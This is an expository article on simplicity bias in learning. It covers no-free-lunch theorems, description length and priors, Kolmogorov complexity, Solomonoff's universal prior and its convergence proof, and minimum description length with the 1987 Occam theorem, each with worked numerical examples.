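# Simplicity bias in learning and the case that simpler representations generalise better

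## Why learning from data needs a preference among hypotheses

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to favour simpler hypotheses when the data do not decide between them. A hypothesis is any rule that gives an output for every possible input, such as a formula that turns a patient's measurements into a diagnosis, or a neural network with one particular setting of its weights. The learner sees some inputs with their correct outputs (the training data) and picks a hypothesis. It generalises if that hypothesis also performs well on cases outside the training data. The advice to pick the simpler hypothesis is called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It is not obvious why this advice should lead to better predictions, since nothing in logic links a formula's shortness to its truth.

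Neural networks and many other learners first turn an input into an internal code, called the latent representation, and then predict or act from that code. People have also long hoped that simpler codes generalise better to new cases. So we can ask both why a simpler hypothesis should predict better and why a simpler internal code should.

### Counting the functions that fit

A learner cannot avoid preferring some hypotheses to others, as a small example shows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses functions whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The learner observes that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it sends 0.

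Sixteen inputs are still open, and each can go to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. Fixing the value at 0 leaves fifteen inputs open, so 19¹⁵ of these functions (about 15 quintillion) send 0 to 7, and the same number send it to each of the other values. The three observations have ruled out all but one in 6,859 of the original functions, but each possible value at 0 still accounts for exactly one nineteenth of those that remain.

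Both f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit the data, because the added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. At 0, however, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives −352. Most people would answer 0 anyway, because f₁ fits so neatly.

The general statement is a counting version of a no-free-lunch theorem. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed cases, k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations, and at any unseen input k^(n−m−1) of them take each possible value. A learner that uses only the training data makes the same prediction whichever of these functions is the true one, so its prediction at a given unseen input is correct for only a fraction 1/k of them. Bayesian reasoning does not help by itself, because a statistician who begins with equal probability on every function will still give probability 1/k to each value at each unseen input after any number of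 observations. To do better, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data equally well.

Researchers dispute how much follows from this. David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a person who guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the days before. Every rule is right every time in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the remaining one. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the result to cross-validation,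 the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on data held back from training. If every problem counts equally, choosing the algorithm that does worst on the held-back data beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

The result depends mostly on that last condition, that every problem counts equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming the next example is always a coin toss, however many examples one has seen. Learning is then impossible by assumption, so all learners unsurprisingly do equally well on average. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a tool and does not believe in it, and that a theorem of the same form holds when one averages over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that weighting those distributions equally needs justification too.

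The objection seems right, but it leaves intact a weaker result, which is all that the case for an inductive bias requires. For any fixed rule that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it fails and another rule succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods are not fixed rules. Besides the data, they take a model that the user chooses for each problem, and theory can show that they make good use of whichever model they are given. This justifies the methods, but the user must still choose the model.

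### Why past success does not supply the preference

Experience of which kinds of rule tend to hold does not remove the need for a preference among hypotheses, because learning from that experience is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same count to a series of problems. If the 19¹⁹ functions in the example are numbered, a series of problems is itself a function, from the position in the series to the number of the correct answer. Even if the learner sees the complete answer to every past problem, each of the 19¹⁹ functions comes next equally often among the series that match those answers.

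Wolpert makes the same argument with two professors. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. One rule predicts that Smith's will go on winning, and a contrary rule predicts that Jones's will start to win. Without an assumption about which universes are likely, the contrary rule does better in as many universes as the first rule does. This is David Hume's problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that expecting inductive reasoning to keep working because it has worked in the past is itself an induction, so the argument is circular.

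Evolution does not remove the need for an initial bias, even though it seems to have produced good learners from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this on a toy model. An infinite population of creatures each computes some function on the 19 elements, and each day a creature survives only if it gives the right output for that day's input. The right function is f₁, and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population was a uniform sample of all functions, one in nineteen of the creatures still alive after day three survives day four, which is no better than chance. Selection here does exactly what Bayes' rule does to a prior. It cannot create a bias from a uniform start, but it can sharpen one that is already in the population. Real populations surely had one, because simple molecular machinery computes some functions far more readily than others.

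### Short codes and high probabilities

There are two common and interchangeable ways to make a preference among hypotheses precise. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a prior probability, a number for how plausible it is before any data arrive. A coding theorist writes each hypothesis in some code and counts the bits, which gives its description length.

Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, starts from a code for three symbols in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split any run of bits into symbols without separators. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

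Unambiguous codes have a budget. Kraft's inequality states that a prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on exists if and only if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

The proof in Gács's (2021) *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* assigns each codeword the stretch of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. A codeword of l bits gets a stretch of length 2^(−l). Since no codeword begins another, the stretches do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given codeword lengths that satisfy this bound, one can cut stretches of the corresponding lengths from the left end of the interval, longest first, and read off the codewords.

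Under Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, where L(h) is the length of the codeword for hypothesis h. Any code therefore defines a prior, P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). Conversely, any prior defines a code with lengths L(h) = −log₂ P(h), rounded up to whole bits. A hypothesis with prior probability 1/2 gets a one-bit codeword, and one with probability 1/1024 gets a ten-bit codeword. Saying that a hypothesis has a short code is thus equivalent to saying that it has a high prior. Few hypotheses can have short codes, since at most 2^k can have a code of k bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts *any* assignment of lengths that satisfies Kraft's inequality as a complexity measure.

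The two codes below both cover three hypotheses that fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11: f₁, f₂ and a third function g, where g(x) = x except that g(0) = 5.

| Hypothesis | Prediction at 0 | Code A | Prior under A | Code B | Prior under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/4 |
| f₂ | 9 | 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| g | 5 | 11 | 1/4 | 11 | 1/4 |

Codes A and B are both valid prefix codes. A learner that prefers the shortest description predicts 0 under code A and 9 under code B, and it follows Occam's razor in both cases. Code B could arise naturally, for example from a programming language in which f₂ is a built-in instruction. In that language, f₂ takes one word to write, while f₁ takes that word plus a correction that subtracts (x−4)(x−8)(x−11).

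Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Solomonoff Induction* that a hypothesis is simple only relative to some description-length function, just as it is probable only relative to some distribution. Any prior therefore amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. Familiar standards of simplicity, such as low polynomial degree, are relative in the same way. Low degree favours f₁, but it works badly for the function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, even though that function is easy to describe in a sentence.

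One safeguard is to fix the code in advance. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the sender and receiver of a message have to agree on a code before they communicate. This matters for learning too, because once the data are known, one can always design a code that describes them in a single bit. Advance agreement prevents this tailoring, but it doesn't determine which code to use. The most ambitious proposal is to use programs for a universal computer as the code, which leads to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

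### Three claims about simplicity

People who say that simplicity explains successful learning may mean that the world is simple, that a preference for simplicity leads to good predictions whatever the world is like, or that neural networks have such a preference. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

There is some direct evidence that the world is simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. They counted the bits for the network's weights, the decompression code, and the labels given the network's predictions. For most of the tabular datasets and for two standard collections of labelled images, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. Random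 labels can almost never be compressed like this, because at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences can shrink by more than k bits. Even a 20-bit saving has a chance of less than one in a million. These datasets, at least, did not come from the uniform distribution of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the finding and ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why it is low. The compressors were neural networks, so the experiment shows that the labels are simple in a language that suits neural networks. Expecting the same of the next dataset is an induction from past success, which is circular in the way already described.

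A modest form of the claim that simplicity helps in any world is defensible, though the full claim sounds too good to be true. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald replies that a preference for simple models is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Suppose the data follow the exponential function plus noise, for inputs between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals the exponential function, but with few data points it is still wise to fit a low-degree polynomial, because the best-fitting of *all* polynomials will also fit the noise and may predict terribly. As the data accumulate, a learner that minimises total description length moves to higher degrees and approaches the true curve.

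With a small sample, the strategy guarantees a small generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on new cases and the error on the training data, but it does not guarantee a small error. In the example with 19 elements, there are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so the guarantee against a misleading fit is the same for both sets. But if the truth is f₂, a learner restricted to the straight lines will usually fit even its training data badly once it has three or more points. The strategy also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Yang and colleagues prove that a language model that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data can be perfect on further data of the same kind and fail on other data, because the shortest rule was a shortcut, such as copying an answer that was visible in the text.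 So "whatever the world is like" needs qualification, at least for guarantees of this type. Solomonoff's and Hutter's theorems give another type of guarantee, which compares a learner with its rivals instead of with the truth.

Whether neural networks prefer simple functions is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short expressions generate, and that even language models with random, untrained weights showed the same bias. This bias alone does not explain generalisation, because a network that strongly favours simple functions would do badly if the truth were complicated by the same measure. Sterkenburg therefore treats the discovery of such a bias as a starting point, after which researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

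### Four things that may be simple

In the examples so far, "simple" has mostly meant that a single function, such as f₁, has a short description.

Much of statistics is about sets of functions instead. Grünwald remarks that it is not very accurate to call an individual polynomial simple or complex, and that these terms should describe sets, such as the first-degree polynomials or the hundredth-degree ones. The distinction matters because every function, however contorted, belongs to some small set. For example, f₂ belongs to the second set of 361 above, and also to the set that contains only f₂. A set can still be used to give each of its members a description length, which is the base-2 logarithm of the set's size if all members are treated alike. This length is about 8.5 bits for a straight line on the 19 elements, 17 bits for a member of the full set of 130,321 polynomials of degree three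 or less, and nearly 81 bits for an arbitrary function.

The weights of a network are a third candidate. One can count them and multiply by the bits needed to store each, or measure their overall size, on the view that small weights produce smooth functions. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so neither measure is the same as the simplicity of that function. Sets of functions with the same number of adjustable parameters can also differ in how rich they are. Grünwald describes a test of two laws from psychophysics that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength. Stevens' law is a power function and Fechner's is a logarithm, and each has two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though the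 data came from Fechner's.

Finally, complexity can be measured on the latent representation. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) splits a learner into an encoder, which turns the input into a latent variable, and a decoder, which turns the latent variable into a prediction. It then bounds the generalisation gap by the complexity of the latent variable. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (2025) measures that complexity as the average number of bits needed to encode the latent variables under a chosen prior, and contrasts it with measures that depend on the model's parameters. The choice of prior is again a choice of language. The two kinds of measure can differ greatly. A network with a billion weights may reduce every photograph to one of ten symbols, which takes at most four bits. A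 one-line program that passes the photograph on unchanged is far shorter than the network, but its latent code is as long as the photograph.

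## Solomonoff's universal prior and its prediction theorem, 1960 to 1978

Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, so a general theory of learning needs a language that suits more than one kind of problem. Ray Solomonoff proposed computer programs as that language, first in a 1960 technical report and then in two 1964 papers.

Solomonoff was continuing a project of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Solomonoff reduced this to finding the probability of each possible next symbol given the symbols seen so far, as Sterkenburg (2016) explains in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four ways of doing this. In one of them, a string of symbols has a high prior probability if a universal computer can produce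 it from short inputs, or from many different inputs. Solomonoff thought the first method was probably equivalent to the other three but could not prove it, and the paper contained few rigorous results.

### The length of the shortest program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a fixed set of instructions. A universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine once it receives a description of it, much as a laptop can run any program. Choose one universal machine U as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

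K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A number made of a thousand nines has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A thousand random digits take about 3,300 bits to store, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print them.

The definition extends to anything one can write as a string. For a probability distribution μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. In the version of K used for prediction, the programs form a prefix code, so the numbers 2^(−K(μ)) can serve as a prior.

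The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov came to the same measure in 1965 while studying randomness (Sterkenburg, *Universal Prediction*, 2018). Richard von Mises had defined probability as the long-run frequency in an endless random sequence, where "random" meant that no betting system could pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. But real data are finite, and for any finite sequence, a betting system with the winning positions written into it will win. Kolmogorov therefore counted only the systems that are simple enough, and he measured a system's complexity by the length of the shortest input with which a universal machine produces it. Gregory Chaitin found the measure independently in the late 1960s, while studying how long a program must be to compute a given binary sequence.

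All three men noticed that the choice of reference machine matters less than one might fear. Suppose V is another universal machine. Since U can imitate V, there is an interpreter for V that runs on U, and it has some fixed length c. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x,

and the same argument with the machines exchanged gives a bound in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem: the complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, which depends on the machines but not on x.

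The theorem is more useful for long strings than for short ones. If each interpreter takes 10,000 bits, switching machines changes the complexity of 100 million random bits by at most about 0.01%. But an arbitrary function on the 19 elements of the earlier example takes only 81 bits to write down, so two such machines could easily rank f₁ and f₂ in opposite orders. Sterkenburg adds that if one fixes two machines and then lets a sequence grow, its complexity per symbol becomes the same on both, but the difference can be as large as one likes if one chooses a machine after fixing the sequence.

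A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. We can therefore approximate K(x) only from above, by finding programs that print x. Every compressed file, together with its decompressor, gives an upper bound on the complexity of the original.

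### Feeding a computer with coin flips

Prediction needs a probability for strings that may continue. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's construction rigorous around 1970, using what are now called monotone machines. A monotone machine reads its input one bit at a time and adds bits to its output, but never erases any. Feed a universal monotone machine with fair coin flips. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A given input of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

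M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the inputs p that are just long enough to make the machine write x. The prediction for the next bit b is the conditional probability M(b | x) = M(xb)/M(x).

The machine may write x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. A function with this shortfall is called a semimeasure, whereas for a probability measure the two always add up to exactly the probability of x.

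A tiny machine, far from universal, shows how this works. If the first input bit is 0, the machine copies the remaining input bits to its output. If the input begins with 100, it writes ones forever. On any other input it writes nothing. When the input bits are fair coin flips, the copied bits are too, so the machine contains two hypotheses: a fair coin, with a code of one bit, and "all ones", with a code of three bits.

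If the output begins with ten ones, the input began either with 100, which has probability 1/8, or with 0 and then ten ones, which has probability 1/2048. The total is 257/2048. For eleven ones, the total is 1/8 + 1/4096, or 513/4096. Dividing the second total by the first gives the probability of another one, 513/514, or about 0.998. The fair coin was at first four times as probable as "all ones", but it gives ten ones a probability of 1/1024, so "all ones" is now 256 times as probable as the coin.

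A third hypothesis, "ones until position 11, then zeros", fits the ten ones equally well. Its code is longer, say 12 bits, because it has to contain the number 11. "All ones" therefore has 2⁹ = 512 times the prior probability of this rival. Both hypotheses predicted all ten bits perfectly, so the data leave that ratio unchanged, and only the code lengths favour "all ones". The probability that the next bit is a one falls only slightly, to 513/515 or 0.996.

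For every n, a universal machine has a program that prints n ones and then a zero, and specifying n takes about K(n) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M gives a zero after n ones a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. M therefore gives a higher probability, though still a tiny one, to a zero after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers are more often significant in a structured world.

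The same authors compare M with the rule of succession of the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule gives a further success the probability (s+1)/(n+2), which is 11/12 after ten ones. The rule follows from spreading the prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Any exact bias then has prior probability zero, including the bias that always yields ones, and no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. Someone who uses this prior and has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, out of a population of a million gives only a 0.1% probability that all million are black. The tiny machine with its first two hypotheses gives "all ones" a probability of 99.6% after only ten observations. One can repair Laplace's prior by reserving some probability for the hypothesis of interest, but the universal prior already does this for every computable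 hypothesis.

### Proof of the convergence theorem

The coin-flip definition is equivalent to a weighted average over hypotheses. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where ν runs over a list that includes every computable probability measure. (The two forms agree up to a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to the bounds below and which the formulas leave out.) The tiny machine shows why the forms agree: the first coin flips pick a program, and the program turns the remaining flips into a random sample from its own distribution.

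Levin let the list include semimeasures because no program can list exactly the computable measures. Such a program would have to determine which machines will keep writing for ever. A program can, however, list all monotone machines, including those that stop writing, and the average over this larger list is itself on the list. M is also semi-computable, which means that a computer can try more and more inputs for longer and longer to produce estimates that rise towards M(x), but can never determine how close they are.

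Hutter credits the convergence theorem to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. The theorem concerns a sequence of bits drawn from an unknown computable measure μ, and its proof is short.

It starts from dominance. No term in the sum for M is negative, so M is at least as large as the term for μ:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every x.

Next comes the log loss, the penalty of −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. Multiplying M's successive predictions for the bits of x gives M(x), so M's losses add up to −log₂ M(x). In the same way, a predictor that knows μ has a total loss of −log₂ μ(x). The difference between them is M's regret, and by dominance

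log₂ ( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ).

This holds for every sequence, whether or not μ produced it. So for any computable μ, M never falls more than K(μ) bits behind the predictor based on μ.

Now suppose that μ produced the data. The expected regret at each step is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ's and M's probabilities for the next bit, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is never negative, and by the previous argument its expected sum over all time is at most K(μ) bits.

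It remains to turn divergence into ordinary error. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a one, and q the probability that M gives to it. Pinsker's inequality states that the divergence in bits is at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)². With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, for example, the divergence is 0.0294 bits and the inequality promises at least 0.0289. (If M's two probabilities add up to less than one, the divergence only grows, so the inequality still holds.) Adding up over all steps gives the theorem:

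expected sum of (p − q)² over all time ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound as K(μ) ln 2, twice as large, because they count the error on ones and the error on zeros separately.

For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected total squared error is under 35, however long the sequence runs. On average, M's probability can be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,466 steps, and by 0.5 or more at no more than about 139. Because the total stays finite over an infinite sequence, the squared errors must tend to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The theorem does not give a step after which the errors stop, and a large error can still come late. Hutter later proved related bounds for other ways of scoring predictions.

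### What the theorem assumes about the data

The proof does not require i.i.d. data, that is, cases drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The probability of the next bit may depend on the whole past in any computable way. A source that follows one rule for a million bits and then switches to another is still a single computable source, so the theorem's bound already covers the errors caused by the switch. The source's complexity is at most about the sum of the complexities of the two rules, plus the bits needed to specify when the switch happens.

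Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The original theorem limits M's total squared error to about 350,000. A later version, which bounds only the errors still to come, replaces K(μ) with the complexity of the source *given the data so far*, plus a small term. Once the data include the image, this complexity is only the length of a program that copies it, so few errors remain. If the future is quite unlike the past, the past does not help to describe the source and the bound stays high. Hume thought that induction has to assume that the future resembles the past. The later bound depends on how closely it does, so it holds without that assumption.

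The theorem assumes that the source is computable, and people disagree about how strong this assumption is. Rathmanner and Hutter consider it very weak, since every known physical system seems to follow rules that a computer could simulate if it had access to random bits. Sterkenburg replies that computability is about what *we* can calculate, and that decades of debate have given little reason to impose it on nature. The regret bound doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares M with computable predictors on any sequence. If some computable predictor does well on a sequence, M does nearly as well, even if the sequence is not computable.

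The prediction theorem is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. When every binary sequence is equally likely, the source is a fair coin. A very short program can describe a fair coin's probabilities, so M soon gives each bit a probability close to one half, and no predictor can do better.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer program can have M's guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's papers, in a volume about Carnap. Putnam required an ideal method of induction to eventually detect any computable pattern and to be computable itself, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

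Sterkenburg gives a short, simplified version of the proof, which constructs a computable sequence that a given computable predictor predicts badly. The procedure computes the predictor's probabilities for the first bit and picks a value with a probability of at most one half. It then feeds that bit to the predictor, picks the second bit in the same way, and continues. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it. The predictor gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per step, while a predictor that uses the procedure to compute each bit in advance loses nothing.

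Laplace's rule is easy to defeat by always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability. It starts by giving each value a probability of one half, so let the first bit be 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is 0. Both probabilities are now one half again, and the next bit is 1. Continuing this way produces 101010…, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never learns to predict. A more sophisticated predictor would fail in the same way, but on a more complicated sequence.

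Nobody can carry out this procedure against M, because it requires computing M's predictions. These are harder to compute than M itself. A prediction is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and as estimates of both numbers rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions are not even semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If the predictions could be approximated from below, one could build a computable sequence by writing ones until the approximation showed that M gave another one a probability above one half, then writing a zero and starting again with ones. That probability would always pass one half eventually, because M converges on any sequence that ends in ones for ever. M's predictions would then be badly wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which the convergence theorem rules out.

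Anyone who uses M to make a prediction has to stop approximating it and commit to an answer. If a program decides when to stop, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two common defences of M conflict. One answers the worry about the reference machine by saying that different versions of M converge, and the other answers the worry about incomputability by saying that M can be approximated, but different computable approximations do not always converge. Rathmanner and Hutter still value M as a "gold standard", like perfect play in chess, which is also out of reach but which chess programs usefully approximate.

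### Whether simplicity or dominance does the work

Sterkenburg argues that the convergence theorem does not prove Occam's razor, although it appears to. M gives more probability to sequences with short programs and provably converges to the truth, but in his view these two facts do not imply that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

The proof also works if the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are replaced by any other positive weights w(ν) that add up to at most one. Dominance still holds, and every later step goes through with −log₂ w(μ) in place of K(μ). The same argument therefore proves convergence for a learner that prefers complicated hypotheses.

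The example shows this if we exchange two of the codes, so that "ones until position 11, then zeros" has three bits and "all ones" has twelve. After ten ones, the learner with the exchanged codes assigns a probability of only 0.004 to another one. If the truth is "all ones", the eleventh bit is another one, which eliminates the favoured hypothesis. The learner's probability for another one then jumps to 0.75, and after twenty ones it is 0.999. Both learners converge, but this one's total regret is at most 12 bits, compared with at most 3 for the original learner.

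Sterkenburg reaches the general conclusion through a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They proved that varying the universal machine in the definition of M gives exactly the same set of predictors as taking all weighted averages, with semi-computable weights, over semi-computable semimeasures. One can therefore describe any version of M without mentioning short programs, as a Bayesian learner that assumes the source is "effective", Sterkenburg's word for semi-computable. The supposed proof of Occam's razor then amounts to the claim that a learner that assumes an effective source will succeed if the source is effective. Any Bayesian learner with a countable list of hypotheses likewise succeeds if the list includes the truth.

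A more general version of the theorem further weakens the link with short programs. Feeding the machines flips of a biased coin yields the same set of predictors. If ones come up 90% of the time, an input of ten ones has a probability of 35%, while an input of four zeros has a probability of one in ten thousand, so shorter inputs are no longer always more probable. For this reason, Sterkenburg says that these predictors are good because of their dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

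In 2011, Rathmanner and Hutter derived Occam's razor from a principle that does not mention simplicity, and they regard this as a fundamental justification of the razor. They assume that some program of at most ℓ bits generates the world, and they treat all 2^ℓ inputs of length ℓ as equally likely. A program of k bits runs the same way whatever bits follow it, so it accounts for 2^(ℓ−k) of these inputs, a share of 2^(−k). A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program.

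The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on which cases one counts as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter show how much this can matter with the example of drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. One person might treat every *number* of black balls as equally likely, and another every *sequence* of colours. About 10³⁰⁰ sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none, so the second person is almost certain of a roughly even split, while the first has no reason to expect one. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the universal prior largely escapes this problem because, by the invariance theorem, changing the description changes the prior by no more than a constant factor, though that factor can be large.

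They also argue that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. If ξ is the predictor that results from some other computable prior, M falls behind it by at most about K(ξ) bits. But M can beat a learner with a narrow list of hypotheses, such as Laplace's, by an unlimited margin. This argument does not single out one version of M, since any two versions dominate each other, meaning that each is at most a constant worse than the other.

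The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the theorem *proves* Occam's razor. Dominance is enough for convergence, and it requires only that the prior give the true source some positive weight. But dominance alone explains little about success with limited data. Suppose there are 1,000 bits to predict. A learner who assigns probability one half to every bit loses exactly 1,000 bits. If a prior gives the true source a weight of 2^(−20), a learner using it is guaranteed to lose at most 20 bits more than the best possible predictor. If the weight is 2^(−5,000), the guarantee allows a regret of 5,000 bits, so it offers no improvement over constant guessing. Both learners converge eventually, but the strength of their guarantees depends on the true source's initial weight. Whether short programs on a given machine deserve a large weight is a question about the world that the theorem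 does not answer.

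## Description length and error bounds in statistics, 1978 to 1999

No program can compute the universal prior, so choosing models by description length requires a more limited language. Statisticians replace the set of all programs with a short list of models, such as "the data are coin flips", and a code for the numbers in each model. Anyone can then work out the code lengths with a calculator. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed this in 1978 under the name minimum description length (MDL). Chris Wallace and David Boulton had used much the same idea in 1968 to sort objects into classes. They chose the number of classes that gave the shortest message describing both the classes and the objects in them.

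### A model choice in bits

An MDL message has two parts, one for the model and one for the data encoded with the model's help:

total length = L(model) + L(data | model).

L(model) is the number of bits needed to specify the model and its parameters. L(data | model) is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the data, which is the model's total log loss. Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model with the smallest sum of the two. Because code lengths and prior probabilities are interchangeable, this is also the model with the highest posterior probability under the prior that the code defines.

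Suppose a weather station records 100 days, of which 30 are wet. Wet days tend to come together. Of the 30 days that follow a wet day, 18 are wet, compared with only 12 of the 70 that follow a dry day. There are four candidate models, so naming one takes 2 bits. Stating a probability to the nearest tenth takes 4 bits.

| Model | Name | Probabilities | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 | 0 | 100 | 102 |
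| One chance of rain (0.3) | 2 | 4 | 88.1 | 94.1 |
| Two chances of rain (0.6 after a wet day, 0.2 after a dry day) | 2 | 8 | 75.7 | 85.7 |

The fourth model has a separate probability of rain for each pattern of the last two days. Its four probabilities take 16 bits, so MDL chooses it only if it encodes the data in fewer than 67.7 bits. Otherwise MDL chooses the model with two probabilities of rain. With only ten days of data in the same proportions, the totals for the first three models would be about 12, 14.8 and 17.6 bits, and MDL would choose the fair coin.

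The same calculation determines how precisely to state a parameter. Three decimal places would take 10 bits per probability instead of 4, and would save less than half a bit on these data. Rissanen found that with n observations the best precision costs about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, which is 3.3 bits here. (Prequential coding, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) applies to neural networks, needs no separate model part, because it encodes each observation with a model fitted to the earlier ones.)

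### The Occam theorem of 1987

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth supplied a guarantee about new cases, which a short message about old data does not provide by itself. They used Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, in which the learner sees i.i.d. examples labelled by an unknown target rule. Given enough examples, the learner must output a hypothesis that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error of at most ε on new cases. Such a learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An efficient PAC learner also needs time and data that grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger and as ε and δ shrink.

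Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner can output a *nearly* shortest hypothesis that fits all the examples, and that this is good enough. The result matters because finding the shortest one is NP-hard for some kinds of rule, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. If the target rule is s bits long and there are m examples, the learner may return any consistent hypothesis of up to s^β · m^α bits, where β and α are constants and α is less than 1. The hypothesis may grow with the data, but more slowly than the data do. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani explain the condition on α in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their 1994 textbook. A learner can always fit the examples by storing them in a table, at a fixed number of bits per example, but nobody would expect the table to predict new cases.

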